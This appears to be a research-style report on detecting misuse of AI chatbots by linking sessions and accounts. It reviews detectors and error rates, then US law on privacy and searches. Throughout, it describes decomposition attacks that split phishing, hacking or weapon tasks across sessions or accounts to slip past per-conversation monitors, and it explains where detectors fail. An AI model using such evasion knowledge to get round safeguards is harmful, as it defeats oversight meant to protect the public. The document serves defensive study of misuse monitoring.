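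Under Anthropic's new system, alerts go to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. This works well when an employee or a thief is misusing the account but badly when the customer is the culprit, although Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check all traffic. Ordinary users don't get this privacy. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that OpenAI's scheme excludes the consumer versions of ChatGPT, which never had zero retention.

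Wheeler concedes that once someone downloads a model and runs it on their own computer, the developer cannot see how it is used. Anthropic fears that distillation will widen this gap, because another developer who copies Claude's abilities can release them in a downloadable model without Claude's safeguards.

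## How well does detection across sessions and accounts work?

Several research teams have built detectors that combine evidence from separate conversations. In tests, most of these detectors catch more misuse than monitors that judge one conversation at a time. They also flag innocent users, and because nearly all traffic is innocent, even a low error rate produces far more false flags than correct ones.

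In all these tests, the researchers split harmful tasks into parts and spread them over separate sessions or accounts. They knew which conversations belonged to an attack, so they could measure recall (the share of attacks caught). A company monitoring real users can't measure recall, and neither can a bank.

Recall, the share of misuse that a detector catches, means little on its own, because a detector that flags everybody has perfect recall. It has to be reported with the false positive rate, the share of innocent users or conversations that the detector flags. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) treats recall at a chosen false positive rate as a key measure, because a company can stop or review only a small share of its innocent traffic.

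### Adding up what one user has obtained

Magnet, the detector that Isak and Dressman propose, keeps a running record of what each user has obtained. Experts first list the components each kind of attack requires. A language model then reads the chatbot's answers in each session, but not the user's prompts, and marks each component 1 if the user obtained it and 0 if not.

Suppose an attack has four components and a user's three sessions produce the marks 1000, 0010 and 1000. Magnet merges them with a logical OR, which puts a 1 wherever at least one session has a 1:

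$$1000 \lor 0010 \lor 1000 = 1010.$$

The user has two of the four components, and the third session adds none because it only repeats the first. The operator chooses what share of the components triggers a flag. A 50% threshold would flag this user, but a 75% threshold would not. A reviewer can also see which components led to the flag, which makes mistakes easier to spot than with a suspicion score alone.

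Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. The first detector judged each session separately. The second, which they call a compression detector, picked the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's sessions and had a language model judge them together.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
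| Compression | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | about 95.5% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Magnet's precision here follows from its recall and F1, a measure that combines precision $P$ (the share of flags that are correct) and recall $R$ into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The F1 score is closer to the lower of precision and recall than their ordinary average is, so a detector can't make up for poor recall with excellent precision. With 96.2% precision and 44.6% recall, the ordinary average is 70.4%, but the F1 score is 61.0%.

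Most of the improvement comes from combining sessions, not from Magnet's method of doing so. Isak and Dressman describe the test set as balanced. If that means 168 attacks and 168 harmless histories, the percentages correspond to 75 attacks caught by the single-session detector, 121 by the compression detector and 126 by Magnet. Magnet's lead of five attacks over the compression detector is too small to establish that it is better, but the 46 and 51 more attacks that these two caught than the single-session detector are good evidence for combining sessions.

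Magnet's precision would be much lower on a real service, where few users are attackers. On the same reading, it wrongly flagged 6 of the 168 harmless histories, or 3.6%. Suppose a service has a million users and one in a thousand is an attacker. At the same rates, Magnet would catch 750 of the 1,000 attackers and wrongly flag about 35,700 of the 999,000 other users, so only about 2% of its flags would be correct. The true figure might be higher, because the harmless histories apparently included failed attacks as well as real ChatGPT conversations, and ordinary users may look less suspicious than failed attackers.

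Adding innocent sessions to the attackers' histories hardly changed any detector's F1, which matters because most of what an attacker types may be harmless. But Magnet's marks never expire, so a web designer who builds login pages in March and writes a client's newsletter in November could slowly acquire the profile of a phisher. For ChatGPT's safety summaries, by contrast, OpenAI consulted mental health experts on how much earlier context is relevant and how long the model should consider it. A provider using Magnet would need a similar rule for malware or weapons, and Isak and Dressman do not test one.

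Magnet also finds only attacks that experts have described in advance. The tests covered only phishing and incendiary devices, so it is unknown how well the method works for biology, where the list of components would be longer and more open to dispute.

### Why reading everything is not enough

Because models can now read very long texts, a provider might give one a user's whole history and ask whether it contains an attack. Azarafrooz (2026) tested this in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, using attacks against workplace agents with defined duties, such as customer support or software deployment. Each attack spanned roughly 20 to 40 sessions.

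In the harder of two test sets, a model caught 14 of 26 attacks when it judged each session separately and 13 when it read the full history. With the full history, it found five attacks that were not visible in single sessions but missed six that the session-by-session check had caught. It apparently failed to pick out the few suspicious sessions among the many ordinary ones, even though every history fitted within the amount of text it could take in at once.

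The model did better when it read only the 50 messages that ranked highest for suspicion, which a program had selected beforehand. It caught 19 attacks this way. It also wrongly flagged only three of the 14 innocent histories that Azarafrooz had designed to look suspicious, compared with seven when it read everything and nine when it read session by session.

The numbers are small and all three readers used models from one company, so the exact ranking may not hold elsewhere. Still, the result agrees with Isak and Dressman's test, in which a selection of 20 messages worked nearly as well as Magnet. A provider that stores more conversations does not automatically catch more misuse, because it also has to find the few that belong together.

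Related requests are difficult to find because parts of the same project can look very different. Someone building a robot may ask about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration in separate sessions. A program that looks for similar wording would probably miss the connection. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, trained a small model to retrieve past queries that serve the same goal, even when their wording differs. A second model then judges the new query together with the retrieved ones.

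Giving one of the judging models five related queries instead of one raised its recall from 52.1% to 74.1%, while precision stayed between 91% and 93%. In a collection of 50,000 real chat queries, the top retrieved result came from the right project 95.7% of the time.

Similar queries from other projects lowered the success rate much more than sheer volume did. When Liao and colleagues added five of them for each search, the rate fell to 77.2%. In the hardest version of the test, none of the five retrieval models they compared got the top result right more than 62.2% of the time for harmful projects. Such mistakes can hurt innocent users as well as let attackers through. For example, the system might retrieve a chemistry teacher's question along with a stranger's questions about timers and batteries, and the judging model could then mistake them for a bomb plot.

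### Grouping requests from all accounts

None of this yet deals with a person who uses several accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor for that case. (Davis Brown also led the 2025 experiment with split biosecurity questions.) It handles each new request in four steps:

1. A language model scores the request from 0 to 1 for suspiciousness, looking only at the conversation it belongs to. On its own, this is what a standard monitor does.
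2. Another model turns the conversation into a list of numbers, $e_t$, that represents its meaning. Conversations about similar things get similar numbers.
3. The program compares $e_t$ with the centre $c_j$ of each existing cluster of conversations and finds the closest, $j^* = \arg\max_j \langle e_t, c_j\rangle$. It adds the conversation to that cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
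4. If the request looks suspicious by itself, or the highest scores in its cluster add up to more than a threshold, a language model reads the most suspicious conversations in the cluster together. It then allows or refuses the request.

The last step adds up the scores, so several weak signals can count as one strong one. Suppose the threshold is 2.0 and a cluster's four highest scores are 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. None of these alone would justify a refusal, but their sum of 2.1 is enough to trigger the closer reading.

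The monitor has to be fast enough to act before the attack is finished. Periodically regrouping all stored conversations, as Anthropic's research tool Clio can, would be too slow. Comparing each request with a limited number of cluster centres is fast, and the compute-heavy reading happens so rarely that about 99% of requests are barely delayed.

This monitor links requests that look like parts of the same job, whether one person or several sent them, without identifying who owns which account. A provider therefore needs no identity documents or payment data to run it. However, the provider may refuse a user's request partly because of what other people have typed. The user could not easily contest that refusal without seeing other people's conversations, which the provider should keep private.

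Brown and colleagues mixed 50 split-up hacking tasks into innocent traffic from coding agents and web chats, and repeated the test five times with fresh innocent conversations. They called all the conversations that serve one attack a campaign, and counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

With 10 innocent conversations for every harmful one, their monitor caught between 81.1% and 87.2% of campaigns, depending on its settings, at false positive rates of 2.35% to 3.09%. The standard monitor caught 75.0% at a false positive rate of 2.72%. With 100 innocent conversations for every harmful one, their monitor caught 65.8% at a false positive rate of 1.47%, and the best standard monitor caught 55% at the same rate. Their monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier, which can mean stopping an intruder who has entered a system before they steal anything.

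Brown and colleagues report that this advantage narrows as innocent traffic grows very large. More innocent users happen to ask for things similar to the attacker's requests, so their conversations join the clusters that hold the attack. The model in the last step reads only a few conversations from each cluster, and mildly suspicious innocent ones can take the place of the attacker's. More clusters will also cross the threshold by chance, so the provider has to raise it to keep false positives down. Weak signals from a real campaign may then no longer add up to enough to cross it.

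The gain is about 6 to 12 percentage points in the lighter traffic and 11 in the heavier, so the figures above don't clearly show the narrowing. Recall was much lower in the heavier traffic, although part of that drop comes from the stricter false positive rate. Nobody has published a test of this monitor at close to the scale of a large chatbot service, where attacks would be far rarer than one conversation in a hundred.

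The size of the gain also depends on how good the standard monitor was. Brown and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, for both monitors. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer kind of monitor that reads a model's internal calculations instead of its text. It detected 93.1% of harmful passages, against 72.7% for a monitor that read the text, when both were set to flag at most 5% of innocent traces. These rates are for passages rather than campaigns, so they can't be compared directly with Brown's. But a better monitor for single conversations would probably catch more split-up attacks without clustering, and it would also give the clustering more accurate scores.

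*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a different design, which gets much lower false positive rates in its own test. It assumes that the provider knows nothing about who sent each request. One model is trained to place requests that serve the same harmful goal close together, and the system blocks a new request if it lands near an earlier one. A second model checks whether the request repeats one the system has already judged, in which case the earlier decision stands. This prevents a popular harmless question from looking like a coordinated attack.

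On a purpose-built collection of 3.62 million requests, TwinGate interrupted more than 76% of harmful projects while blocking fewer than 0.2% of innocent requests. A monitor that reviewed a fixed window of recent requests blocked over 10% of innocent requests. However, models wrote the fragments of both the harmful and the harmless projects, and real users' requests may be less tidy.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same lead author, used a harder comparison set of 11,393 innocent requests for exactly the same pieces of code that the attacks needed. None of the ten detection policies tested, including an adapted TwinGate, could stop the attacks while refusing no more than 1% of these requests. When an attacker and a shopkeeper ask for the same function, they differ in what else each has collected, and a provider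 that can't link either one's requests can't see that difference.

### When innocent groups behave like a campaign

Khilar proves a limit on what any detector can achieve from queries alone. The setting is distillation through many accounts, but the argument applies to other coordinated misuse too. A provider looks at each week's traffic and raises an alarm if some group of accounts appears to be working together. Three quantities matter:

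- $\alpha$ is the highest false-alarm rate the provider will accept, meaning the share of weeks without a campaign in which the alarm goes off anyway.
- $\pi$ is the probability that a week contains an innocent group whose queries look statistically just like a campaign's.
- Power is the share of weeks with a campaign in which the alarm goes off.

However clever the test is, it must satisfy

$$\text{power} \le \frac{\alpha}{\pi}.$$

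Suppose $\alpha$ is 1% and $\pi$ is 20%. Out of 1,000 weeks without a campaign, about 200 contain an innocent group that looks like one, and the provider accepts 10 false alarms. Even if all 10 occur in those 200 weeks, the alarm goes off in 5% of them. A week with a real campaign looks the same as those weeks, so the provider catches at most 5% of campaigns. To catch half, it would have to accept false alarms in at least 10% of weeks without a campaign.

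The proof assumes that the innocent group and the campaign are indistinguishable. If they differ even slightly, the provider can gather evidence over time. Khilar shows that the best possible test then takes about $\ln(1/\alpha)/D$ weeks on average, where $D$ measures how far the weekly scores with a campaign differ from those without one. For $\alpha = 1\%$ and $D = 0.5$, that is about nine weeks, which may be soon enough to stop someone copying a model but not someone assembling a phishing kit.

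Some innocent groups of accounts do share an unusual interest. For example, companies often test a chatbot by running a standard set of questions through several accounts. When Khilar simulated customers doing this with a set of school maths problems, from three or ten accounts, one of the detectors raised an alarm in 79% to 80% of weeks, about as often as it did for real distillation. It could identify the shared interest but not the reason for it.

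In final tests on 17 weeks of real chat traffic that Khilar had set aside, the detectors caught between 86% and 100% of straightforward campaigns, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks. But the campaign's accounts made up 14% to 50% of all accounts in those tests, whereas 50 accounts among 100,000 would be 0.05%. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both kept false alarms near the intended rate and caught most campaigns.

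Detection works much better if the provider already knows some of the accounts. Khilar gave the program 30% of a campaign's 50 accounts and had it look for others whose queries varied in the same way. It recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign in populations of 2,500 to 10,000 accounts, sizes at which detection from queries alone had mostly failed. This result is somewhat optimistic, because the program knew how many accounts to look for and Khilar chose the thresholds knowing which accounts belonged to the campaign. Even so, the improvement is large enough that a provider without those advantages would probably still benefit.

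The first few accounts could come from shared payment methods or network data, which is how Anthropic connected many of the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek. Sun and colleagues also name reliable identity linkage as one way to address the problem they found. Banks, too, identify the customer before they look for patterns. The technical evidence therefore supports identifying users first, but this means the detectors that work best need the most information about users.

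### What a small error rate means at scale

Suppose a provider handles 10 million innocent conversations and 100 campaigns, and both monitors perform as they did in the heavier of Brown's two traffic tests. The cross-account monitor would catch $100 \times 0.658 \approx 66$ campaigns and flag $10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0147 = 147{,}000$ innocent conversations.

| | Standard monitor | Monitor across accounts |
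|---|---|---|
| Campaigns caught | 55 | 66 |
| Campaigns missed | 45 | 34 |
| Innocent conversations flagged | 147,000 | 147,000 |

Combining accounts looks worthwhile for a provider that already runs a standard monitor at this setting, because it catches 11 more campaigns without flagging more innocent conversations. But it would still flag about 2,200 innocent conversations for each campaign it caught, which matters more to a provider deciding whether to act on the flags at all.

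The calculation mixes two units. Recall is measured per campaign, with a campaign counted as caught after a single refusal, while the false positive rate is measured per conversation. Dividing 66 by 147,066 would therefore not give the monitor's precision. If each caught campaign led to ten flagged conversations, there would be 660 correct flags, or about 0.4% of all flags. The calculation also doesn't show how many people are affected, because one user might account for dozens of the false flags.

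It also assumes that the rates from the test hold when attacks are much rarer. If each campaign had ten conversations, there would be 10,000 innocent conversations for every harmful one, a hundred times as many as in the test. Since more innocent traffic makes campaigns harder to find, 66 is probably too high.

The number of false flags could be higher or lower on other services. Brown and colleagues told the monitor to refuse the kind of exercises used in hacking competitions, which some providers might allow, and their innocent traffic came largely from coding agents. A service where most people ask about recipes and homework might see a lower rate. Even there, people who test security systems for a living would probably receive far more than their share of false flags, because they send requests that look like an attacker's every day.

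At its rate, TwinGate would wrongly block fewer than 20,000 requests per 10 million. That is a big improvement if the rate holds up outside the researchers' own data, but the rate is per request, and a conversation may contain many requests.

The harm from a wrong flag depends on what happens next. In Brown's test the monitor refused a request, which is annoying but leaves the user free to ask something else. If a person had to spend five minutes reviewing each of the 147,000 flagged conversations, the work would take 12,250 hours. If every flag became a police report, almost all the reports would be about innocent people. Wrong flags would outnumber the campaigns caught unless the false positive rate fell to about 0.00066%, about 1/2,200 of the rate Brown and colleagues measured.

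A provider could add further checks, as banks do. Bank analysts close more than half of cases without filing a report. No one has demonstrated a second check that clears 99% of wrongly flagged conversations and keeps every real campaign, but even with one, the provider would still have 1,470 innocent conversations flagged alongside the 66 campaigns.

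## What does United States law allow?

United States law largely allows an AI provider to link its own users' sessions, as long as it has been honest with them about what it does. The law is stricter about sharing their conversations with anyone else. If a statute required providers to link sessions, courts would probably treat the linking as a government search, and the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. Bank monitoring avoids this problem because the Supreme Court decided in 1976 that customers have no constitutional claim to privacy in their bank records.

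### What a provider may do with its own chats

The main federal law is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. One part restricts intercepting messages on their way to the recipient. Another part, the Stored Communications Act, protects messages that a provider stores.

The interception rules pose little obstacle. They allow interception if one party to the conversation consents, or if a provider needs it to run the service or to protect its rights and property. A chatbot provider can also argue that it is a party, since the user is writing to its software.

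The Stored Communications Act makes it a crime to access stored messages without permission, but it exempts the company that provides the service. A provider may therefore search its own stored chats for the parts of a phishing kit. The Act treats reading one conversation the same as combining fifty, whether they come from one account or several, so it permits linkage at the first two levels.

Disclosure is another matter. A provider that serves the public may not knowingly reveal the contents of stored messages to outsiders unless an exception applies. The exceptions that matter most here are these:

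- The user has consented.
- The provider has to disclose the messages to run the service or to protect its own rights or property.
- The provider believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury and that the government needs the messages without delay.
- The provider came across the messages inadvertently and they appear to concern a crime, in which case it may give them to the police.

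Suppose a provider's software detects that a user has collected a login page, a mailing script and a list of addresses over three weeks. Nobody's life is in danger, so the emergency exception does not apply. The provider was looking for the pattern, so it would have difficulty arguing that the discovery was inadvertent. The exception for protecting the provider's own rights and property would fit distillation, where the provider is the victim, but it is hard to apply when the targets are a bank's customers.

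The remaining exception is consent, which companies usually try to obtain through their privacy policies, but de Mello Barreto notes that it is often doubtful whether this is legally enough. The exceptions therefore allow the most for explicit threats of violence and the least for fraud and malware, where linking requests is most useful.

The Act is much less strict about names, payment details and network addresses. A provider may give these account records to anyone except the government, and may give them to the government under exceptions much like those above. As far as this Act is concerned, one AI company could tell another the identity of a customer it has banned without needing a safe harbour like the one banks have under section 314(b), but it could not share the customer's chats unless an exception applied.

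### Does the Stored Communications Act cover chatbots?

Congress wrote the 1986 Act for two kinds of services: those that carry messages, such as email, and those that store or process data for the public. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that a chatbot provider is at least one of these, and that the Act protects both prompts and replies. For over 20 years, courts have accepted that data sent between a browser and a website is an electronic communication, even though only a computer is at the other end. They have also treated the words people type into a search engine as the contents of a communication, and a prompt is hard to distinguish from a search query.

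The federal government seems to agree, since a Homeland Security agent cited the Act in a warrant application for OpenAI data. Pfefferkorn concedes that this may show little, because the agent might have copied the passage from a template.

The argument is good, but the Act's wording leaves two gaps. It protects data held by a storage or processing service only if the provider isn't authorized to access the data to provide other services. Chats may therefore not be protected if a company's terms let it use them to improve its products. The Act also allows the intended recipient of a message to consent to its disclosure. If OpenAI counts as the recipient of a prompt, it could give that consent itself, and the Act would protect users very little.

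A federal court touched on the question on December 3, 2026, when US District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep the Tumbler Ridge chat logs under seal. OpenAI had relied partly on the Stored Communications Act, but CP24 reports that Corley found it had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that she also found OpenAI had not shown that the Act covers the killer's second account. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) goes further, reporting that the court rejected the claim that federal communications privacy law applied to the accounts.

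Corley decided only that OpenAI had not proved it had compelling reasons to seal court records. One of OpenAI's several unsuccessful arguments relied on the Act, which it failed to prove applied, but Corley did not rule that chatbots fall outside the Act. The dispute was not about what police need in order to obtain a user's chats, and one district judge's view does not bind other courts.

If an appeals court held that the Act does not cover chatbots, providers could share conversations with the police or each other without relying on the Act's exceptions. Users would then depend on the Constitution, state law and the company's promises for privacy protection.

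### California's privacy law and the Federal Trade Commission

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives the state's residents the right to see, correct and delete the data that larger companies hold about them. A company may use the data only as far as reasonably necessary and proportionate for the purposes it has disclosed, or for other purposes compatible with the context in which it collected the data.

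The law lets a company refuse to delete data that it reasonably needs to resist malicious, fraudulent or illegal actions, or to help prosecute the people responsible. A user who is collecting malware in pieces therefore can't evade detection just by asking the provider to erase each chat. But this exception covers only what is necessary and proportionate, so a company would struggle to justify keeping everyone's conversations indefinitely.

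Personal data under this law includes inferences that a company draws about someone to build a profile. A running score of how suspicious a user's requests look is probably such an inference, so the user could ask to see it. The company might refuse, claiming that the answer would reveal a trade secret. Even so, this gives the user much more than the café owner gets from his bank.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies whose practices are deceptive or unfair, and it has often done so when companies broke their privacy promises. In 2022 Twitter paid $150 million because it had asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts and then used them to target advertising. An AI provider that sold a zero-retention service but secretly stored prompts to look for patterns would be misleading its customers in the same way.

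A provider can avoid a charge of deception by describing its linking plainly, but it could still face a charge of unfairness if the linking is careless. In 2023 the FTC barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. Rite Aid's system had wrongly matched thousands of customers to people on a list of suspected shoplifters, and staff had followed some of them or called the police. A provider that mistakenly linked strangers' accounts and banned people as a result would be doing something similar.

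Users themselves have also started to sue. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action that accuses OpenAI of misleading people about how private their chats are, alleging that outside companies review millions of them without consent. The suit is about human review, not linking, but both rest on the same privacy policy. If the policy is not valid consent to human review, it is unlikely to be valid consent to linking.

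### Why banks can be made to watch their customers

No general federal law obliges providers to look for dangerous users or to report them. In the Tumbler Ridge suits, OpenAI denies that it had a duty to warn anyone. It makes the same denial in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes.

In the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, Congress required banks to keep records and report large cash transactions. Bankers, customers and a civil liberties group challenged the law, but the Supreme Court upheld it by six votes to three in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). The Court reasoned that requiring banks to keep records is not a search, because the government still needs a subpoena or other legal process to see them. It found the reporting requirement reasonable because the banks were parties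 to the transactions.

The decision is a weaker precedent for monitoring chatbot users than it looks. The Court did not rule on whether the cash reports violated customers' rights, because none of the customers who sued had shown that they made transactions large enough to be reported. Justice Lewis Powell, joined by Justice Harry Blackmun, agreed with the result but warned that significantly extending the reporting rules would raise difficult constitutional questions. He wrote that financial transactions can reveal much about a person's "activities, associations, and beliefs". That concern applies more strongly to chats, which can reveal far more.

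Two years later, in *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court did rule on customers' rights. Federal agents investigating a man for running an untaxed whiskey distillery had obtained copies of his checks and deposit slips from his banks. The Court held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them, even though the law required the banks to keep the copies, because he had voluntarily given the banks the information and taken the risk that they would pass it on. This reasoning became known as the third-party doctrine, which *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) extended to the phone numbers a person dials.

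Congress disliked the result and passed the Right to Financial Privacy Act in 1978. A federal agency that wants a customer's bank records must now generally use a subpoena, a warrant or a formal written request. In most cases it must also notify the customer, who can object in court. But the Act does not bind state police, and it gives customers almost no protection when a bank volunteers information. For example, it lets banks file suspicious activity reports without telling the customer.

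### Are chats more like bank records or letters?

Whether a bank-style duty could work for chatbots depends largely on whether the third-party doctrine covers chats. If it does, the Constitution doesn't protect users from a law that makes providers search their conversations and report the results. Several rulings since *Miller* suggest that the doctrine doesn't cover chats.

In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), investigators had obtained thousands of emails from an internet provider without a warrant. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that they needed one because people expect emails to be as private as letters and phone calls. The court said *Miller* did not apply because a bank receives a customer's information to use it, while an email provider only carries messages to someone else.

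That distinction is awkward for chatbot users, because the provider's own software reads and answers the prompt. The court also remarked that a provider might remove its customers' expectation of privacy by announcing that it will "audit, inspect, and monitor" their emails. A clear statement that a company links sessions would protect the company from the FTC, but on this reasoning it could also weaken users' protection against the police.

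In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the third-party doctrine to a week of records showing which cell sites a robbery suspect's phone had used. Each record revealed little, but together they gave the police a detailed account of where he had been. The Court thus recognised that combining records can expose what no single record does. Advocates of linking make the same observation about phishing kits. It supports the arguments for and against linking equally well, because a linked history is better evidence of misuse but also a greater intrusion.

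The U.S. Supreme Court went further in the newest ruling, *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police looking for the man who robbed a Virginia credit union had a warrant requiring Google to supply data on every phone within 150 metres around the time of the robbery. Google gave them anonymous location data for 19 users, then more detail on nine, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. The Court held on June 29, by six votes to three, that this was a search, but left the lower court to decide whether the warrant made it reasonable.

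The U.S. Supreme Court said location data differs from bank records and dialled numbers because it is far more revealing and because people do not really share it, in the usual sense of wanting someone else to see or use it. The Court compared it to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which users regard as their own even when Google stores them. It also rejected the government's argument that two hours of data was too little for Fourth Amendment protection, saying the amendment applies regardless of how much data the police obtain. By that reasoning, the amendment could protect a single chat as well as a linked history.

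Chats easily meet the first test, since people tell chatbots things that no location record would show. Whether they meet the second is more doubtful. Someone who asks Claude about a rash wants the software to use the question, but he probably does not think of himself as telling Anthropic's staff about it. He may also go back to the saved conversation later, as he would to a document. WilmerHale, a law firm that filed a brief in the case supporting neither side, predicts in *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) that courts are more likely to protect material the more users treat it as their own and the more it reveals about them. Both factors favor protecting chats.

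Other judges have leaned the opposite way. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, cites *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. That court ruled before *Chatrie*, but search terms resemble prompts more than location data does. In a civil dispute over evidence, Judge Sidney Stein remarked that ChatGPT users "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI, according to the National Law Review. Stein was not applying the Fourth Amendment, but his wording nearly repeats the reasoning in *Miller*. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting in *Chatrie*, thought search histories and Amazon purchases still fall squarely within the third-party doctrine, though he feared the majority's reasoning could extend to them.

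The Supreme Court would probably protect chats if it decided the question today. Five justices joined the *Chatrie* opinion, which draws a comparison to emails and documents. A sixth, Neil Gorsuch, would discard the third-party doctrine altogether and also questions why people should expect no privacy in their bank records. But there is no ruling on chatbots yet, and *Miller* still applies to banks.

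*Chatrie* also matters because once a provider can search all accounts for related requests, the police can ask it to run such searches for them. The Homeland Security warrant sought the account behind a particular prompt and reply, and Pfefferkorn points out that a company able to find that account could presumably list everyone who typed something similar. Google received its first warrant for data on all the phones near a crime scene in 2016. It received 982 such warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Last year it moved the data onto users' own phones, and it says it can no longer answer these warrants. A chatbot provider that links sessions on its own servers couldn't move its data to users' devices without giving up at least some of the linking.

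### A duty to report and a duty to search

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. Under the private search doctrine, if an airline employee opens a suitcase and finds drugs, the police don't need a warrant to look at what the employee has already seen. Similarly, Anthropic could read a user's threats and report them to the police without raising a constitutional problem, at least if nobody in government had asked it to look.

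The private search doctrine lets the police examine without a warrant only what a private party has already seen. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that an investigator needed a warrant to open images that Google's software had matched to known child abuse material but no employee had viewed. Some other appeals courts disagree. If the Ninth Circuit is right, a provider whose software links 30 conversations may have to let an employee read all 30 before the police can read them without a warrant. Limiting police searches in this way could therefore lead company staff to read more of users' conversations.

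A company's search counts as a government search if the government compels it or is deeply enough involved in it. Section 2258A of title 18 avoids this for child sexual abuse material. It requires online providers to report such material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children when they find it, but expressly does not require them to monitor users or search for it. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), a man convicted of sexually exploiting children argued that Yahoo and Facebook had acted for the government when they searched his accounts. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, reasoning that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching" (quoted in de Mello Barreto) and that the companies were free not to search at all.

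(Section 2258A applies to the same two sorts of business as the Stored Communications Act. If courts decided that chatbots are neither, the duty to report child abuse material might not reach chatbot providers either, which is presumably not a result that anyone wants.)

*Rosenow* distinguishes a duty to report from a duty to search, and a duty to link sessions would be a duty to search. If a statute required every provider to combine each user's sessions over 30 days and report anyone who had obtained most of the components of a listed weapon, a provider could comply only by examining everyone's conversations. It would then lose the freedom not to search, on which the Ninth Circuit relied.

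Banks have no such freedom either. The bank rules and the child abuse rules survive for different reasons, and a duty to link chats would probably have neither one to fall back on:

| Duty | Does the Constitution protect the records? | Must the company look? | Why it is lawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks monitor accounts and report suspicions | No, under *Miller* | Yes | The customer has no protected interest |
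| Online providers report child abuse material | Emails and similar messages, yes, under *Warshak* | No | The search is the company's own |
| AI providers link sessions and report misuse | Probably, after *Chatrie* | Yes | Only if a court finds the search reasonable |

The Supreme Court's reasoning about drug-sniffing dogs is a weak defense of the statute. *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005) allowed the sniff because it discloses only whether contraband is present, and someone defending the statute might argue that software which reveals only crime likewise invades nobody's privacy. But a login page and a mailing script are not contraband, separately or together. The monitors that Brown and colleagues tested would also make too many errors for the comparison to hold, since on a large service they would flag thousands of innocent conversations for each campaign they caught.

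The statute would then have to be reasonable. That ordinarily requires a warrant, and no judge could find probable cause to search every user of a chatbot. Courts make an exception for programmes that serve a special need beyond ordinary law enforcement. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Court upheld drug and alcohol tests of railway workers without warrants because the aim was to prevent accidents, not to prosecute the workers. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), it struck down a public hospital's practice of testing pregnant patients for cocaine and giving the results to the police.

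These two cases suggest that whether the linking is lawful could depend on what happens afterward. A rule that made providers look for bioweapons work and cut off the user, with no routine report to the police, would resemble the railway tests. A rule that made them look for fraud and send every suspicion to a central agency would resemble the hospital's. Of the forms the duty could take, a chatbot version of the suspicious activity report is therefore about the hardest to defend. Even the bioweapons rule would be far from certain to survive a legal challenge, because railway workers had accepted jobs in a heavily regulated industry and most chatbot users have not.

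Lawmakers might try to get the same effect through encouragement, but *Skinner* limits this too. The Court treated even the optional railway tests as government searches, because the regulations had removed the legal obstacles to testing and the government had made clear that it wanted the tests and a share of the results. A safe harbour that only protected providers from lawsuits would probably be acceptable, but heavy pressure to use it might make it unacceptable.

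Courts are more likely to uphold a duty to keep records, provided that the police need a warrant to see them, because *Shultz* upheld a similar duty for banks. De Mello Barreto still thinks chats may need stronger safeguards than bank records did. Suggested safeguards include a ban on using the data for anything except preventing catastrophic harm, independent boards to check that monitoring does not spread, and a right for users to sue if someone misuses their data.

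A court that finds a search unconstitutional can exclude the resulting evidence from trial. An exception applies when investigators reasonably relied on a law or warrant that later proved invalid. The trial judge in *Chatrie* used this exception to admit the location data, so the first few convictions under a linking statute might stand. After that, prosecutors could lose evidence they could have used if the provider had linked the same sessions voluntarily.

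## What do European, British and Canadian privacy laws allow?

An American company may generally link its users' chats unless some rule forbids it. But under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may not even store personal data unless it has one of six legal bases. No EU law orders AI providers to look for misuse, so they need their own justification for linking chats. They can probably justify a narrow version. Scoring every user and reporting the suspicious ones to the police would require a new law, and the EU's Court of Justice is strict about such laws.

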